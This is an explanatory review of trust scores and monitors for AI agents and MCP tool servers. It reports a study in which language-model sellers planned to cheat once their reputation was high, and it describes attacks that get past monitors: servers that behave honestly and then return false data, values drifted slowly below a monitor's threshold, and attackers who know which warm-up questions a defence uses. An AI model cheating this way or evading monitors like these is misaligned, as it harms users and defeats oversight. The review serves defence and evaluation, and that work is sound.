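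None of these rules limits the damage from a single large abuse, because the formula does not include the size of the loss. Stealing $50,000 lowers AgentCap's score by the same 30% as overcharging by $1, and the score recovers after 79 newsletters. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) uses the term "value imbalance" for attacks in which a seller is honest in small deals to gain reputation and cheats in large ones.

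A scorer can make this attack harder by giving credit only for jobs of similar importance, so that sending newsletters no longer helps a server qualify to handle debts. To limit the loss from an attack, the firm has to limit what the server can reach at one time. For example, it could send the server only the addresses for today's three letters instead of the whole customer list.

Language models can find such strategies without being told to cheat. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) had models act as sellers in a simulated market where only reputation restrained them, and examined their plans.

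| Strategy | How the seller uses its reputation | How often the test found such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden exit | Cheats just before leaving the market | 100% |
| Initial window | Cheats early, before buyers' monitoring works well | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Is honest in small deals and cheats in large ones | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Keeps cheating until its score falls | 16.2% |

These figures measure intentions in a simulation, and a market with a foreseeable end gives sellers a reason to plan a final fraud. The figures still show that a score has the least influence on a seller that is about to leave, because that seller no longer needs a good reputation.

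### Why a record cannot prevent the first betrayal

A rule that decides from past conduct alone whether a server may handle the next email can't distinguish between two servers with identical records of 998 clean calls, even if one will stay honest and the other will copy the email. It must allow both or refuse both, so it can prevent the copying only by refusing every honest server with the same record. Requiring a longer record makes no difference, because the dishonest server can keep behaving well until it has one.

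A score can still make betrayal less attractive. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the difficulty that a better reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both the value of staying honest and the amount it can take at once. In a simple version, betrayal pays if

*G* > *q*(*V* + *D*)

where *G* is the one-time gain, *q* the chance of detection, *V* the future profit the party would lose, and *D* a deposit it would forfeit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stolen customer data would bring the developer $2,000, the server should earn $9,600 over the next two years, and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected loss is only $960, so the developer gains by stealing. A deposit of $20,000 raises it to $2,960 and makes honesty the better choice. *Tempting the Agent* likewise finds that reputation is sometimes insufficient on its own and that financial penalties can change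 the agent's incentives.

A trust score can limit further harm after a party starts behaving badly. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated a chip supply chain in which some parties behaved well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. Their reputations ended up as low as those of parties that had always behaved badly, and the paper concludes that the strategy offers no long-term advantage. But a low final score does not show how much a party gained while its score was falling.

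*DART* (2026) shows this delay in a test of a reputation system for teams of agents. One malicious agent's score fell from 0.50 to 0.06 in two rounds, and the system removed it in round 32. Two others that mixed attacks with honest work lasted until rounds 41 and 50. The team's success rate dropped to 87.6% during the attacks and recovered to 99.8% afterwards.

A trust score is more vulnerable if it stops updating after an initial test. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studied networks of agents that set their trust in one another by asking warm-up questions. An attacker that knew which questions were part of the warm-up answered them correctly and then defeated the defence for every model tested. Occasional updates after the warm-up largely restored the protection. The paper describes this attack as a worst case, since a real attacker might not know when the test ends. Updates depend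 on bad outcomes, so they come too late to prevent the first one.

### TrustShiftProbe

A host that cannot predict when a server will first send a false response may still be able to detect that response before the agent acts on it. TrustShiftProbe, published by Rostamzadeh and colleagues in August 2026, tests how often agents accept false responses from a server that has behaved well until then. The server returns unaltered responses before call *N* and altered ones from call *N* onwards. The switch depends only on the number of calls, not on the wording of a request. Some tasks have a fixed switch point and others a random one, and each session allows at most 15 tool calls.

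The benchmark tested six models on 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attacks and four domains: financial analysis, navigation, browser use and software repositories. The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent received an altered response. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

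Attacks succeeded in 69.5% of these sessions. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5, at 60.2%, and highest against GPT-4.1, at 74.1%. SHIELD, a monitor that checks each response before the agent sees it, reduced the overall rate to 42.7%. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged across the six models.

| What the server did after the switch | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
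|---|---|---|
| Withheld the data | 99% | 99% |
| Imitated a partial permission failure and omitted limits on using the data | 94% | 37% |
| Removed privacy notices | 91% | 42% |
| Returned genuine data about the wrong entity | 91% | 74% |
| Reversed a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 88% | 39% |
| Changed values gradually over several calls | 77% | 40% |
| Imitated a failure in other software and cut the data short | 53% | 37% |
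| Gathered secrets in pieces through several tools | 24% | 12% |
| Reached for secrets outside the tool's job | 9% | 7% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that agents readily accept false data but usually resist attempts to steal secrets. They suggest that models have learned in training to ignore suspicious instructions in tool results, whereas nothing marks a false number as suspicious. However, the two attacks that removed restrictions or privacy notices led agents to disclose protected data more than 90% of the time. Agents are apparently much better at resisting requests to leak data than at noticing that a warning is missing.

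All the tasks mainly involve retrieving information. None includes an irreversible action, such as submitting a payment, so the results do not show how agents would behave when a mistake has worse consequences.

### How SHIELD works

SHIELD takes the honest phase as its baseline and checks later responses in three tiers, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. The structural tier looks for fields on a warning list, empty results where earlier ones had content, fields that have gone blank, and responses that leave out the requested item. This takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.
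2. The statistical tier compares numbers, field names, the count of records and the timing with the baseline. It flags a number that lies too far outside the earlier values, measured against the spread of their middle half.
3. The semantic tier asks a language model to compare the response with an earlier honest one, the task and the requested item. The model labels it clean, suspicious or compromised.

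If any tier raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the response and gives the agent an error message.

SHIELD helps most when an attack leaves a visible trace. It cut attack success rates by more than half for attacks that removed notices, omitted limits or reversed results. The rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8% in browser tasks, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in repository tasks. Repository responses are large and have many fields, so normal responses vary more and a small change is harder to spot.

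When a server withholds data, SHIELD can detect the gap but cannot supply what is missing, so the user's task still fails. This counts as a successful attack, although a quick error message that names the server is better for the user than a silent failure. Across the other eight attacks, SHIELD lowers the average success rate from 66% to 36%, which is a fairer measure of how well it protects agents from deception.

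A more serious gap is that the checks may miss real data about the wrong entity. If Mara's agent asks for one customer's debt and the tool returns another customer's real figures, the format is correct and the amounts are plausible, so the structural and statistical tiers have nothing to flag. The semantic tier does compare the response with the requested item, but the published rates appear to be based on the other two tiers' flags, so they don't show how much it would help. A reliable check would need a second source, such as the firm's own accounts.

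SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest traffic, a rate Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. If this is the rate per call, as their weighting suggests, and errors are independent, a session of 15 honest calls has a 70% chance of at least one false flag. A firm could tolerate these false flags if each one only made the host repeat the call or consult another source, but not if each one lowered the server's trust score.

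### Does the honest phase disarm the model?

Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the 69.5% rate direct evidence that the honest phase, not the altered response, makes the agent vulnerable. They reason that an agent would refuse the same manipulation far more easily on the first call. Showing this would require running the same attacks without an honest phase. They report no such results, although their framework allows the test by setting *N* to 0, which makes the server malicious from the start. If the rate without an honest phase were 65%, the phase would account for only 4.5 percentage points.

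Other experiments suggest that tools can often mislead agents without first returning accurate results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools that returned plausible but false results. On average, the agents included the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of cases when it came from web search, 40.1% when it came from another agent's report and 35.5% when it came from a program that runs code. The search figure is close to TrustShiftProbe's average, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

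Lack of knowledge does not fully explain these errors. On search questions that the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted the false answer 56.4% of the time. Some models noted the conflict in their reasoning. But across search and code tasks, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers where they adopted false content.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that a good record makes agents check less. The paper uses a game in which checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games, a kind of comparison TrustShiftProbe lacks. With a consistently reliable teammate, four of the six models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. Two smaller models changed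 little.

If the teammate failed twice after three reliable games, the checks increased again, to 2.5 a game for Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart. An attacker who spaces out its abuses may therefore attract less suspicion from the model and also give its trust score time to recover. Chen ran each sequence with failures only ten times per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

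Two further studies found opposite effects of earlier interactions on agent safety. *ClawSafety* (2026) found, in eight cases with two models, that longer conversations made agents more willing to follow harmful instructions from trusted sources, up to about 40 turns. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a few ordinary tasks made seven models less willing to carry out harmful requests, improving their safety results by 9 to 52 points. The studies tested different types of attack, and neither isolated the effect of a server's good record.

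An honest phase probably reduces checking, but nobody has shown that it causes most of TrustShiftProbe's successful attacks. A firm's agent should therefore check important results from the first call.

### Clean baselines and slow drift

Behaving well at first also has a drawback for the attacker. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that a server's good behavior during vetting gives a monitor a baseline that it can later use to catch the server. If the server attacks immediately, the monitor may instead learn the altered responses as normal.

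SHIELD calibrates a new baseline in each session. If a server returns accurate data on Monday but false data from the start of Tuesday's session, the false data would shape Tuesday's baseline. The host should therefore save the baseline from vetting and compare later sessions with it. It should store that baseline with the tool's hash, so that a new version triggers a review instead of silently resetting the baseline.

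A patient attacker can also make each change too small to notice, which *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists as gradual behaviour drift. Suppose a tool converts customers' debts into another currency, the true exchange rate stays the same, and the monitor allows a deviation of 5%. The server could then raise the converted amount by 1% with each call.

- If the monitor compares each answer with the original baseline, it raises an alarm on the fifth altered call, when the total change reaches 5.1%.
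- If it compares each answer with the average of the previous five, the deviation settles at about 3%. The monitor never raises an alarm, and after 70 calls the answer has doubled.

A fixed baseline catches the drift but also raises false alarms when real exchange rates move. A moving baseline adapts to changes in the tool's answers whether or not the changes are honest. The host can use the moving baseline for routine checks and periodically compare the tool's answer with an independent source.

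SHIELD reduced the success rate of gradual changes from 77% to 40%, but each session had at most 15 calls, so the attacker had to move fairly fast. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a slower attacker could stay below the detection threshold, and they leave the effect of different speeds to future work.

Zhou and colleagues propose a shared reference to which MCPShield users could contribute evidence of drift and signatures of malicious servers. This would help a user whose own baseline is poisoned, provided that other users began using the server earlier or that it treats them differently. But the reference would rely on reports from strangers, so it would need the same protection against Sybil identities as any other reputation system.

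A monitor that only compares a server's responses with a baseline would have missed the copying in postmark-mcp, because nothing in the responses needed to change.

### Tests a server cannot prepare for

An attacker can behave well during a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. *ProbeID* (2026) uses this to detect impostors that take over a known server's name. It sends the same test calls to the suspect and the genuine server and compares their answers. An impostor that knows a fixed set of tests can answer all of them correctly, however many there are. If the tester secretly draws *m* tests from a larger collection, and the impostor answers a share ρ of possible inputs correctly, the chance of catching it approaches

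1 − ρ^*m*

A set of 22 secret tests has about a 90% chance of catching an impostor that is honest on 90% of inputs. If the impostor is honest on 99% of inputs, the tester needs about 230 tests for the same chance.

*ProbeID* also tested the method on 16 tasks with servers that had turned malicious. With the check, the host refused 102 calls, and the number of tasks affected by false values fell from 15 to nine. The remaining errors came from two tools whose tests missed the change. One kept information between calls that its tests had not set up, and the other accepted too few different inputs.

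This method needs a genuine server for comparison, and Mara's firm has no such server to compare with an email server from a single developer. The testing also has to continue after approval, because a server that waits until its hundredth real call to attack will pass every earlier test.

For agents, the firm can compare several answers to the same request. *MiniRep* (2026) does this in debates among agents, where current evidence can reduce an agent's influence even if it has a strong reputation. It also limits the influence of groups of agents that share an underlying model. Mara's firm could have two vendors translate an important letter and ask a person to review any difference in the amount or the deadline. Even a vendor with a perfect record would then be checked on the letter where it could gain the most from cheating.

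## Acting on the score and checking that it works

Suppose a scorer gives a tool 0.95 and Mara's agent is deciding whether to call it. The decision should depend on the job as well as the score, because 0.95 is more than enough for some calls and far too low for others. The firm also needs evidence that the score is reliable, which it can get by comparing the scorer's earlier scores with how the tools then behaved.

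### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let *p* be the probability that a tool behaves well on the next call, *B* the benefit if it does, and *L* the loss if it does not. Not using the tool has a value of zero.

1. The user gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so the average gain from a call is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.
2. The call is worth making if this is above zero, which means that *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*.
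3. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

In this example with invented amounts, the agent uses one tool to look up postcodes and another to pay suppliers. A correct postcode saves Mara a minute, worth $1, and a wrong one costs her $0.50 to notice and correct, so the threshold for the postcode tool is 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.33. Paying a $5,000 invoice saves her time worth $2, but a payment to the wrong account loses $5,000, so the threshold for the payment tool is 5,000 / 5,002, or 0.9996.

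The two jobs need different thresholds. If the firm used 0.33 for both, a payment tool with a score of 0.95 would qualify, and the firm would lose an average of $248 per payment. If it used 0.9996, a new postcode tool, whose mistakes cost only 50 cents each, would need 2,500 clean calls to qualify under a Beta score with a flat prior.

*B* is the tool's advantage over the next best way of doing the job. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a mathematical model of delegation, the user can always do the task herself, so an agent saves her only her own effort minus its fee. A firm that could not survive losing $5,000 should also enter a larger *L*.

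These costs differ between users, so a scorer cannot set the threshold for them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for its own situation. Some scores are still used with a single cut-off. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) labelled servers "safe" if a scanner gave them at least 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and treated the labels as ground truth.

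The formula also needs a probability rather than a points total. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, takes a weighted sum of ten component scores on a scale of 0 to 100. It caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical components scores 29.9 or less. With equal weights, an agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else would get a total of 93. If its security score fell to 29.9, the total would drop to 30. The cap is a sensible veto, but neither 93 nor 30 estimates how often the agent will behave well.

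### Fixed permissions and changing trust

Most hosts make no such calculation when an agent acts. The 2025 review by Shi and colleagues divides an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true), intention (what it plans) and permission (what the system allows). Beliefs and intentions can change within seconds while permissions stay fixed, and attacks as different as poisoned tools and hidden instructions exploit this same mismatch.

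One of their examples involves no attacker. In December 2025, the agent built into the Doubao AI Phone reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. Users had asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale bargains, and it tapped the screen so fast that the services flagged it as a bot. The agent had permission to simulate taps, but nothing checked how it used that permission.

Their remedy is the safety margin ratio, which divides trust by the risk of the action. The review counts the origin of an outside tool towards trust in the plan, and the origin of the data the tool returns towards trust in the agent's beliefs. It defines risk as the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread. Taking the highest prevents a low rating from hiding a high one.

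This rule would be the same as the cost threshold if risk were set to *L*/(*L* + *B*) and the required ratio to 1. But the review's risk rating leaves out the benefit, and its examples require higher ratios. For the phone, it rates the risk at 0.9 and requires a ratio of 1.2. A perfect trust score of 1 gives a ratio of only 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, so no agent could pass. Trust is also a product of five ratings, so an agent rated 0.9 on each gets a trust score of only 0.59.

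Shi and colleagues made up the ratings in their examples, so the examples illustrate the rule but don't test it. Their diagnosis is more convincing than their calculations, so a host should recheck permissions as trust changes but derive the threshold from actual costs.

### Graded responses

A host has more options than using a tool or refusing it. For a tool with a middling score, it can choose among several restrictions:

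- **Read only:** the tool can look things up but not change anything. This prevents false payments and deletions, but not leaks, because a tool can still pass on what it reads.
- **Spending or volume limits:** the tool can pay up to $50, or email at most three customers a day.
- **Human approval:** a person confirms each call.
- **Isolation:** the tool runs with no access to real data or to other tools.

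Sheriff (2025), in *Techniques for Deriving an LLM Agent Trust Score*, proposes using a score to decide in real time when a workflow needs a person. The costs can determine where that point lies. Let *c* be the cost of Mara's time for one approval, and *k* the share of bad calls she spots. The average gain from asking her is

*pB* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)*L*

Asking is better than refusing if this is above zero, and better than letting the tool act alone if *p* is below 1 − *c*/(*kL*). The table applies both rules to the payment tool, with a benefit of $2 and an approval cost of $0.50, assuming Mara spots nine in ten bad payments.

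| Largest possible loss | Refuse below | Ask Mara | Let the tool act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 to 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| $50 | 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $5 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.89 |

Mara's approval helps little with $5,000 payments because she misses one bad payment in ten, and each miss is expensive. A spending limit helps far more. Under a Beta score with a flat prior, a new payment tool with a $50 limit could start work under her supervision after three clean test calls and act alone after 89. With $5,000 at stake, it would need 333 clean calls before the firm should ask her to approve its payments. The firm should not raise the limit just because small payments went well, since an attacker may behave honestly until the amounts are worth stealing.

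The response to an alert should also depend on how often that kind of alert is correct. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP Registry and checked 294 alerts by hand. Of these, 56% were correct, but the share ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for code that might let an outsider run commands. Kraishan recommends using the reliable kinds of alert as automatic checks and confirming the unreliable kinds with further code analysis before involving a person. One person judged all the alerts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

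### Restoring a permission

If a host withdraws and restores a permission at the same threshold, it will switch the permission off and on repeatedly when the score hovers around that threshold. The host can avoid this by leaving a gap, for example withdrawing the permission below 0.8 and restoring it only at 0.9. The gap also means that an agent that abuses a permission must behave well for longer to regain it. Under AgentCap's rule, an agent at 0.8 that commits one anomaly would need 148 normal outcomes to reach 0.9, compared with 79 to return to 0.8.

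The gap between the suspension and restoration thresholds can be too wide for ordinary tools. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, a tool that succeeds on 90% of its calls has an average score of 0.86. If restoration requires 0.9, the tool might stay suspended for a long time before a lucky run of successes raises its score enough. The restoration threshold should be one that an acceptable tool normally reaches.

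A blocked tool makes no calls, so it produces no evidence that could raise its score. *The Confidence Game* includes this in its model, where a user who keeps a task for herself learns nothing about the agent. Suppose a firm blocks any tool whose Beta score falls below 0.5, and a new tool that succeeds on 95% of calls starts at exactly 0.5. If its first call fails, its score drops to 0.33 and the firm never uses it again. The firm would lose about one in 20 such tools this way.

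AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) can make the trap harder to escape, because it counts refused requests as anomalies. If a sandboxed agent keeps making requests that are refused, its score falls further, and somebody would have to intervene to release it.

Making old failures count less over time would eventually unblock a tool, but it would also let an offender recover by waiting. A host can instead offer trial jobs in which failure would do little harm. The payment tool could make 20 transfers of $1 between the firm's own accounts, risking at most $20. The host could also send a blocked lookup tool the same harmless questions as its replacement and compare the answers. The host should restore permissions in steps as the tool passes trials, because a dishonest developer can pass them too. After a confirmed theft, the firm should keep the tool blocked even if it does well in trials,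 unless independent evidence shows that the cause is gone.

Trial jobs also reveal mistakes in the threshold. Without them, the firm's log contains outcomes only for tools it allowed, so nobody can tell how many of the blocked ones were honest. The firm could estimate that number by giving trials to a random sample of blocked tools.

Permanent caution also has drawbacks. In Chen's game, agents that kept checking everything spent more, hesitated longer, and failed more often from indecision than from misplaced trust.

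### Hard limits whatever the score

There is a good case for permission limits that no score can lift. A tool's record can't show that its developer plans to start stealing tomorrow, but a $50 limit caps the loss per payment even if the tool's score is 1. A limit is also easier to check because it requires no prediction. On the Doubao phone, a cap on taps per second could have kept the agent below the speed that looked robotic, without a trust score.

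For example, AgentCap's sample banking policy requires the agent to have permission to check the balance before it can send money. Permission to pay covers one call and expires after 30 seconds. AgentCap also rejects a recipient whose details come only from untrusted text, such as a note in a transaction record, but accepts one that the user named. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, no attack succeeded in either benchmark, although each result comes from a single run.

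But Mara's firm can't use limits alone to choose between two permitted tools. If two translation agents have the same narrow permissions and one often gets amounts wrong, both still satisfy every limit. The firm needs a score, or some other evidence of quality, to pick the better one.

*CADMAS-CTX* (2026) proposes a way to make this choice when one agent has much less evidence behind it. It ranks agents by

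μ − γ√*u*

where μ is the average of the Beta distribution, *u* its uncertainty, and γ the user's aversion to risk. Another agent gets the task only if its result beats the delegating agent's own by a set margin. Suppose a new translator has done ten jobs out of ten well and an established one 880 out of 1,000. Their Beta scores are 0.92 and 0.88, so the newcomer leads. If *u* is the variance and γ is 1, the results become 0.84 and 0.87, and the established translator gets the job.

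Keeping a separate score for each skill may also help, because an agent that is good at translation can be poor at bookkeeping. But *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) warns that a single overall score is hard to beat if agents are not specialized, and that filling gaps in one skill's record with evidence from another can bias the result.

A limit also lowers *L* in the cost formula. This lowers the threshold, so a tool can start work with less evidence. The firm should set limits first, based on the largest loss it can accept, and then use scores to choose among the tools that can work within them.

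### Testing a score against later incidents

A score is meant to predict, so the most direct test is to go back to an earlier date and see whether it did:

1. The tester picks a past date and calculates every tool's score using only the evidence available then. A vulnerability that somebody reported a month later must not affect it.
2. The tester decides in advance what counts as an incident, such as a malicious release or a confirmed vulnerability.
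3. The tester includes every tool that had a score on that date, even if it has since disappeared. Internet-facing MCP servers often vanish within days, and leaving them out could hide the worst cases.
4. The tester counts the incidents over the next six months among tools with high, middling and low scores.
5. The tester repeats the count with a simple alternative, such as ranking tools by the size of their code. A complicated score is worth its cost only if it predicts better.

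The main obstacle to testing a trust score is a shortage of recorded incidents. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of only 24 validated vulnerabilities, most without an exact publication date. Without that date, a tester can't tell whether the score came before the vulnerability became public.

Even with good dates, 24 incidents would be weak evidence of whether the score works. Suppose half of all servers have high scores, and those servers have half as many incidents as the rest. About eight of the 24 incidents would then involve high-scored servers and 16 low-scored ones. But a worthless score would produce a split at least that favourable about 8% of the time by chance.

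Popular tools also tend to have more reported incidents because researchers examine them more closely, so a good, widely used tool can have more known flaws than a bad one that nobody has checked. The tester should compare tools with similar numbers of users, or have someone inspect a random sample of tools from each score band.

### What studies of package scores have found

Researchers have done more work on ordinary software packages. OpenSSF Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, automatically checks a project's GitHub repository for security practices such as code review. It rates each of 18 practices from 0 to 10 and averages the ratings, weighted by risk.

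*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 npm and PyPI packages. Each extra point was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and the total score explained only 4% of the variation. Models that used the individual practices explained at most 12%. The researchers suggest that well-run packages are more popular and therefore get more scrutiny. The sample contained only packages with at least one known vulnerability, so the study could not show whether the score distinguishes vulnerable packages from those without vulnerabilities.

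Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied 146,951 npm packages. After they accounted for age, size, downloads and other differences, higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities and quicker updates of outdated dependencies. One analysis also linked higher scores to faster replacement of vulnerable dependencies, but in a comparison of similar packages, high-scoring ones took about 75 days longer to replace them.

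The two studies counted different things, so both results may be right. The first counted reported flaws in the package itself, while the second counted unfixed flaws, including those in dependencies. A careful project may attract more reports but leave fewer flaws unfixed.

The second result may also be partly circular. One of Scorecard's checks lowers a project's rating for open vulnerabilities, and the total score appears to include that check. If so, a package's open vulnerabilities would lower the same score that is supposed to predict them. Neither study compared scores with vulnerabilities discovered after the scores were recorded, so neither shows that Scorecard predicts new vulnerabilities.

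The evidence on MCP servers has the same limitation. Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's stars and the number of scanner findings. After adjusting for code size and age, servers with more stars had fewer serious findings, but neither recent maintenance nor a licence made a reliable difference. Together, the six characteristics in the model explained little about where serious findings occurred.

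Silent changes, such as a rewritten description or a new web address under the same server name, were a more useful sign. Servers with such changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both the changes and the findings. However, the findings come from a scanner at one point in time, not from later incidents.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) comes closer to a forward test because it followed an MCP registry for 89 days. It concludes that ranking servers by their past changes misses too many descriptions that need rechecking. Past changes may therefore help find careless developers, but they are a poor basis for deciding which servers to skip.

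No published study seems to have tested whether a trust score for agents, MCP servers or skills predicts later incidents, although a vendor may have done so privately. DynaTrust, AgentCap and MCPShield were tested on attacks that researchers had prepared, and SkillFortify's weights on constructed cases. These tests can show that a method responds to known attacks, but not that a tool scored 0.9 today will cause fewer problems next year than one scored 0.6.

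### Checking that 0.9 means 0.9

If a score is supposed to be a probability, tools scored 0.9 should behave well about nine times in ten. This property is called calibration. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures it for agents' confidence in their own work, and the same method works for trust scores. The tester sorts predictions into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its actual success rate:

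calibration = 1 − Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |success rate − average score|

Suppose tools scored around 0.9 make 200 calls, of which 176 succeed, and tools scored around 0.6 make 100, of which 75 succeed. The success rates are 0.88 and 0.75, so the scores are off by about 0.02 and 0.15. Weighting these gaps by each group's share of the calls and subtracting the sum from 1 gives 1 − (2/3 × 0.02 + 1/3 × 0.15), or about 0.94. Despite this good overall result, a firm with a threshold of 0.7 would have wrongly refused the second group, so a tester should publish the results for each group as well as the total.

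A score can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing more reliable tools from less reliable ones. If half of all calls go to tools that succeed 99% of the time and half to tools that succeed 81% of the time, a scorer that gives every tool 0.90 is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score can reveal this problem. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for good and 0 for bad, so lower is better. In this example, the Brier score is 0.090 if every tool gets 0.90 and 0.082 if each tool gets its true success rate.

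Small samples cannot confirm high scores. In 100 independent calls to tools scored 0.9, anywhere from 84 to 96 good outcomes is consistent with good calibration. The $5,000 payment requires a score of 0.9996, at which a tester would expect only four failures in 10,000 calls. The calls should also be spread across many tools, because 10,000 calls to one server are evidence about only that server.

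These checks work best for reliability. The score of a server that secretly copies emails could still look well calibrated.

### False alarms and rare attackers

A low false-alarm rate per call can still disrupt most sessions. If each clean call has a probability *f* of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At SHIELD's rate of 7.7%, a clean session of 15 calls has a 1 − 0.923^15, or about 70%, chance of being disturbed at least once. The rate Rostamzadeh and colleagues measured also ranged from 1.0% to 15.5%, depending on the type of attack tested. The table shows the effect of this range, along with the rate a designer would need to disturb only one clean session in 20.

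| False alarms per clean call | Clean 15-call sessions with at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.34% | 5% |
| 1.0% | 14% |
| 7.7% | 70% |
| 15.5% | 92% |

If false alarms instead cluster in certain sessions, for example because one tool returns unusually varied data, fewer sessions are affected. At the extreme, where either every call in a session raises an alarm or none does, only 7.7% of clean sessions would have one. A tester should therefore count affected sessions directly.

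If alarms are independent, waiting for a second one before acting would reduce the share of clean sessions affected from 70% to 32%. But the host would then let the first flagged response through even if it was harmful. That may be acceptable for a tool that handles postcodes, but not for one that handles payments.

False alarms cause a different problem when attackers are rare. Let π be the share of malicious tools, *d* the share of them that a check detects, and *f* the share of honest tools that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged tool is malicious is

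*d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

Kraishan found no openly malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, and calculated that the true share of servers with such instructions is probably below 0.027%. With Gemini 3 Flash, MCPShield detected 98.1% of malicious servers and wrongly rejected 3.2% of honest ones. If 0.027% of servers were malicious, a check with those rates would flag about three malicious servers and 320 honest ones out of every 10,000 servers, so less than 1% of the flagged servers would be malicious.

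A flag from such a check justifies another look at the server but is weak grounds for accusing its developer. If a second, independent check with the same rates also flagged the server, the probability would rise to about 20%, and with a third to 89%. In practice, checks make some of the same mistakes, so the probability would rise less.

Kraishan's limit covers only instructions that a pattern search can find, so malicious servers of all kinds may be more common. The example still shows why accuracy is misleading. At its base rate, a program that labels every server honest is right 99.97% of the time but detects no malicious ones.

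### Measuring delay and the cost of manipulation

A tester can measure how quickly a score responds by running a server that behaves well, switching it to a harmless imitation of an attack, and timing how long the host takes to restrict it. Timing only the change in score could miss a delay of hours while the new score passes through caches. The tester should try different kinds of change, such as new code, a new web address and false answers. The tester should also report false alarms alongside the delay, since a more sensitive threshold usually shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

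With the scorer's permission, the tester can also create a test tool and measure how much money and time it takes to raise its score from 0.6 to 0.9 with false ratings, downloads or easy jobs. The result is most useful when compared with what an attacker could gain from a score of 0.9. A score that costs $20 to raise may be good enough for choosing a postcode tool, but it should never be enough by itself to authorise $5,000 payments.

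### Questions to ask about a score

Someone offering a trust score should be able to answer these questions:

1. What does the score describe: a publisher, an exact version, a running server or an account? What happens to it when that thing changes?
2. What does 0.9 mean? If it is a probability, how often have tools scored 0.9 behaved well, and over how many calls?
3. What evidence is behind it, and how old is that evidence? Schipper labels each signal as attested by a verifiable record, reported by a third party, or inferred by a rule, and classes 20,417 of about 72,000 grades as stale.
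4. Has anyone frozen the scores at a past date and compared them with later incidents?
5. What share of malicious tools does it detect, and how many honest ones does it flag?
6. How long does it take for a harmful change to reach the user's host as a lower score?
7. What would it cost to lift a bad tool above the user's threshold?
8. How can a tool with an undeserved low score recover?
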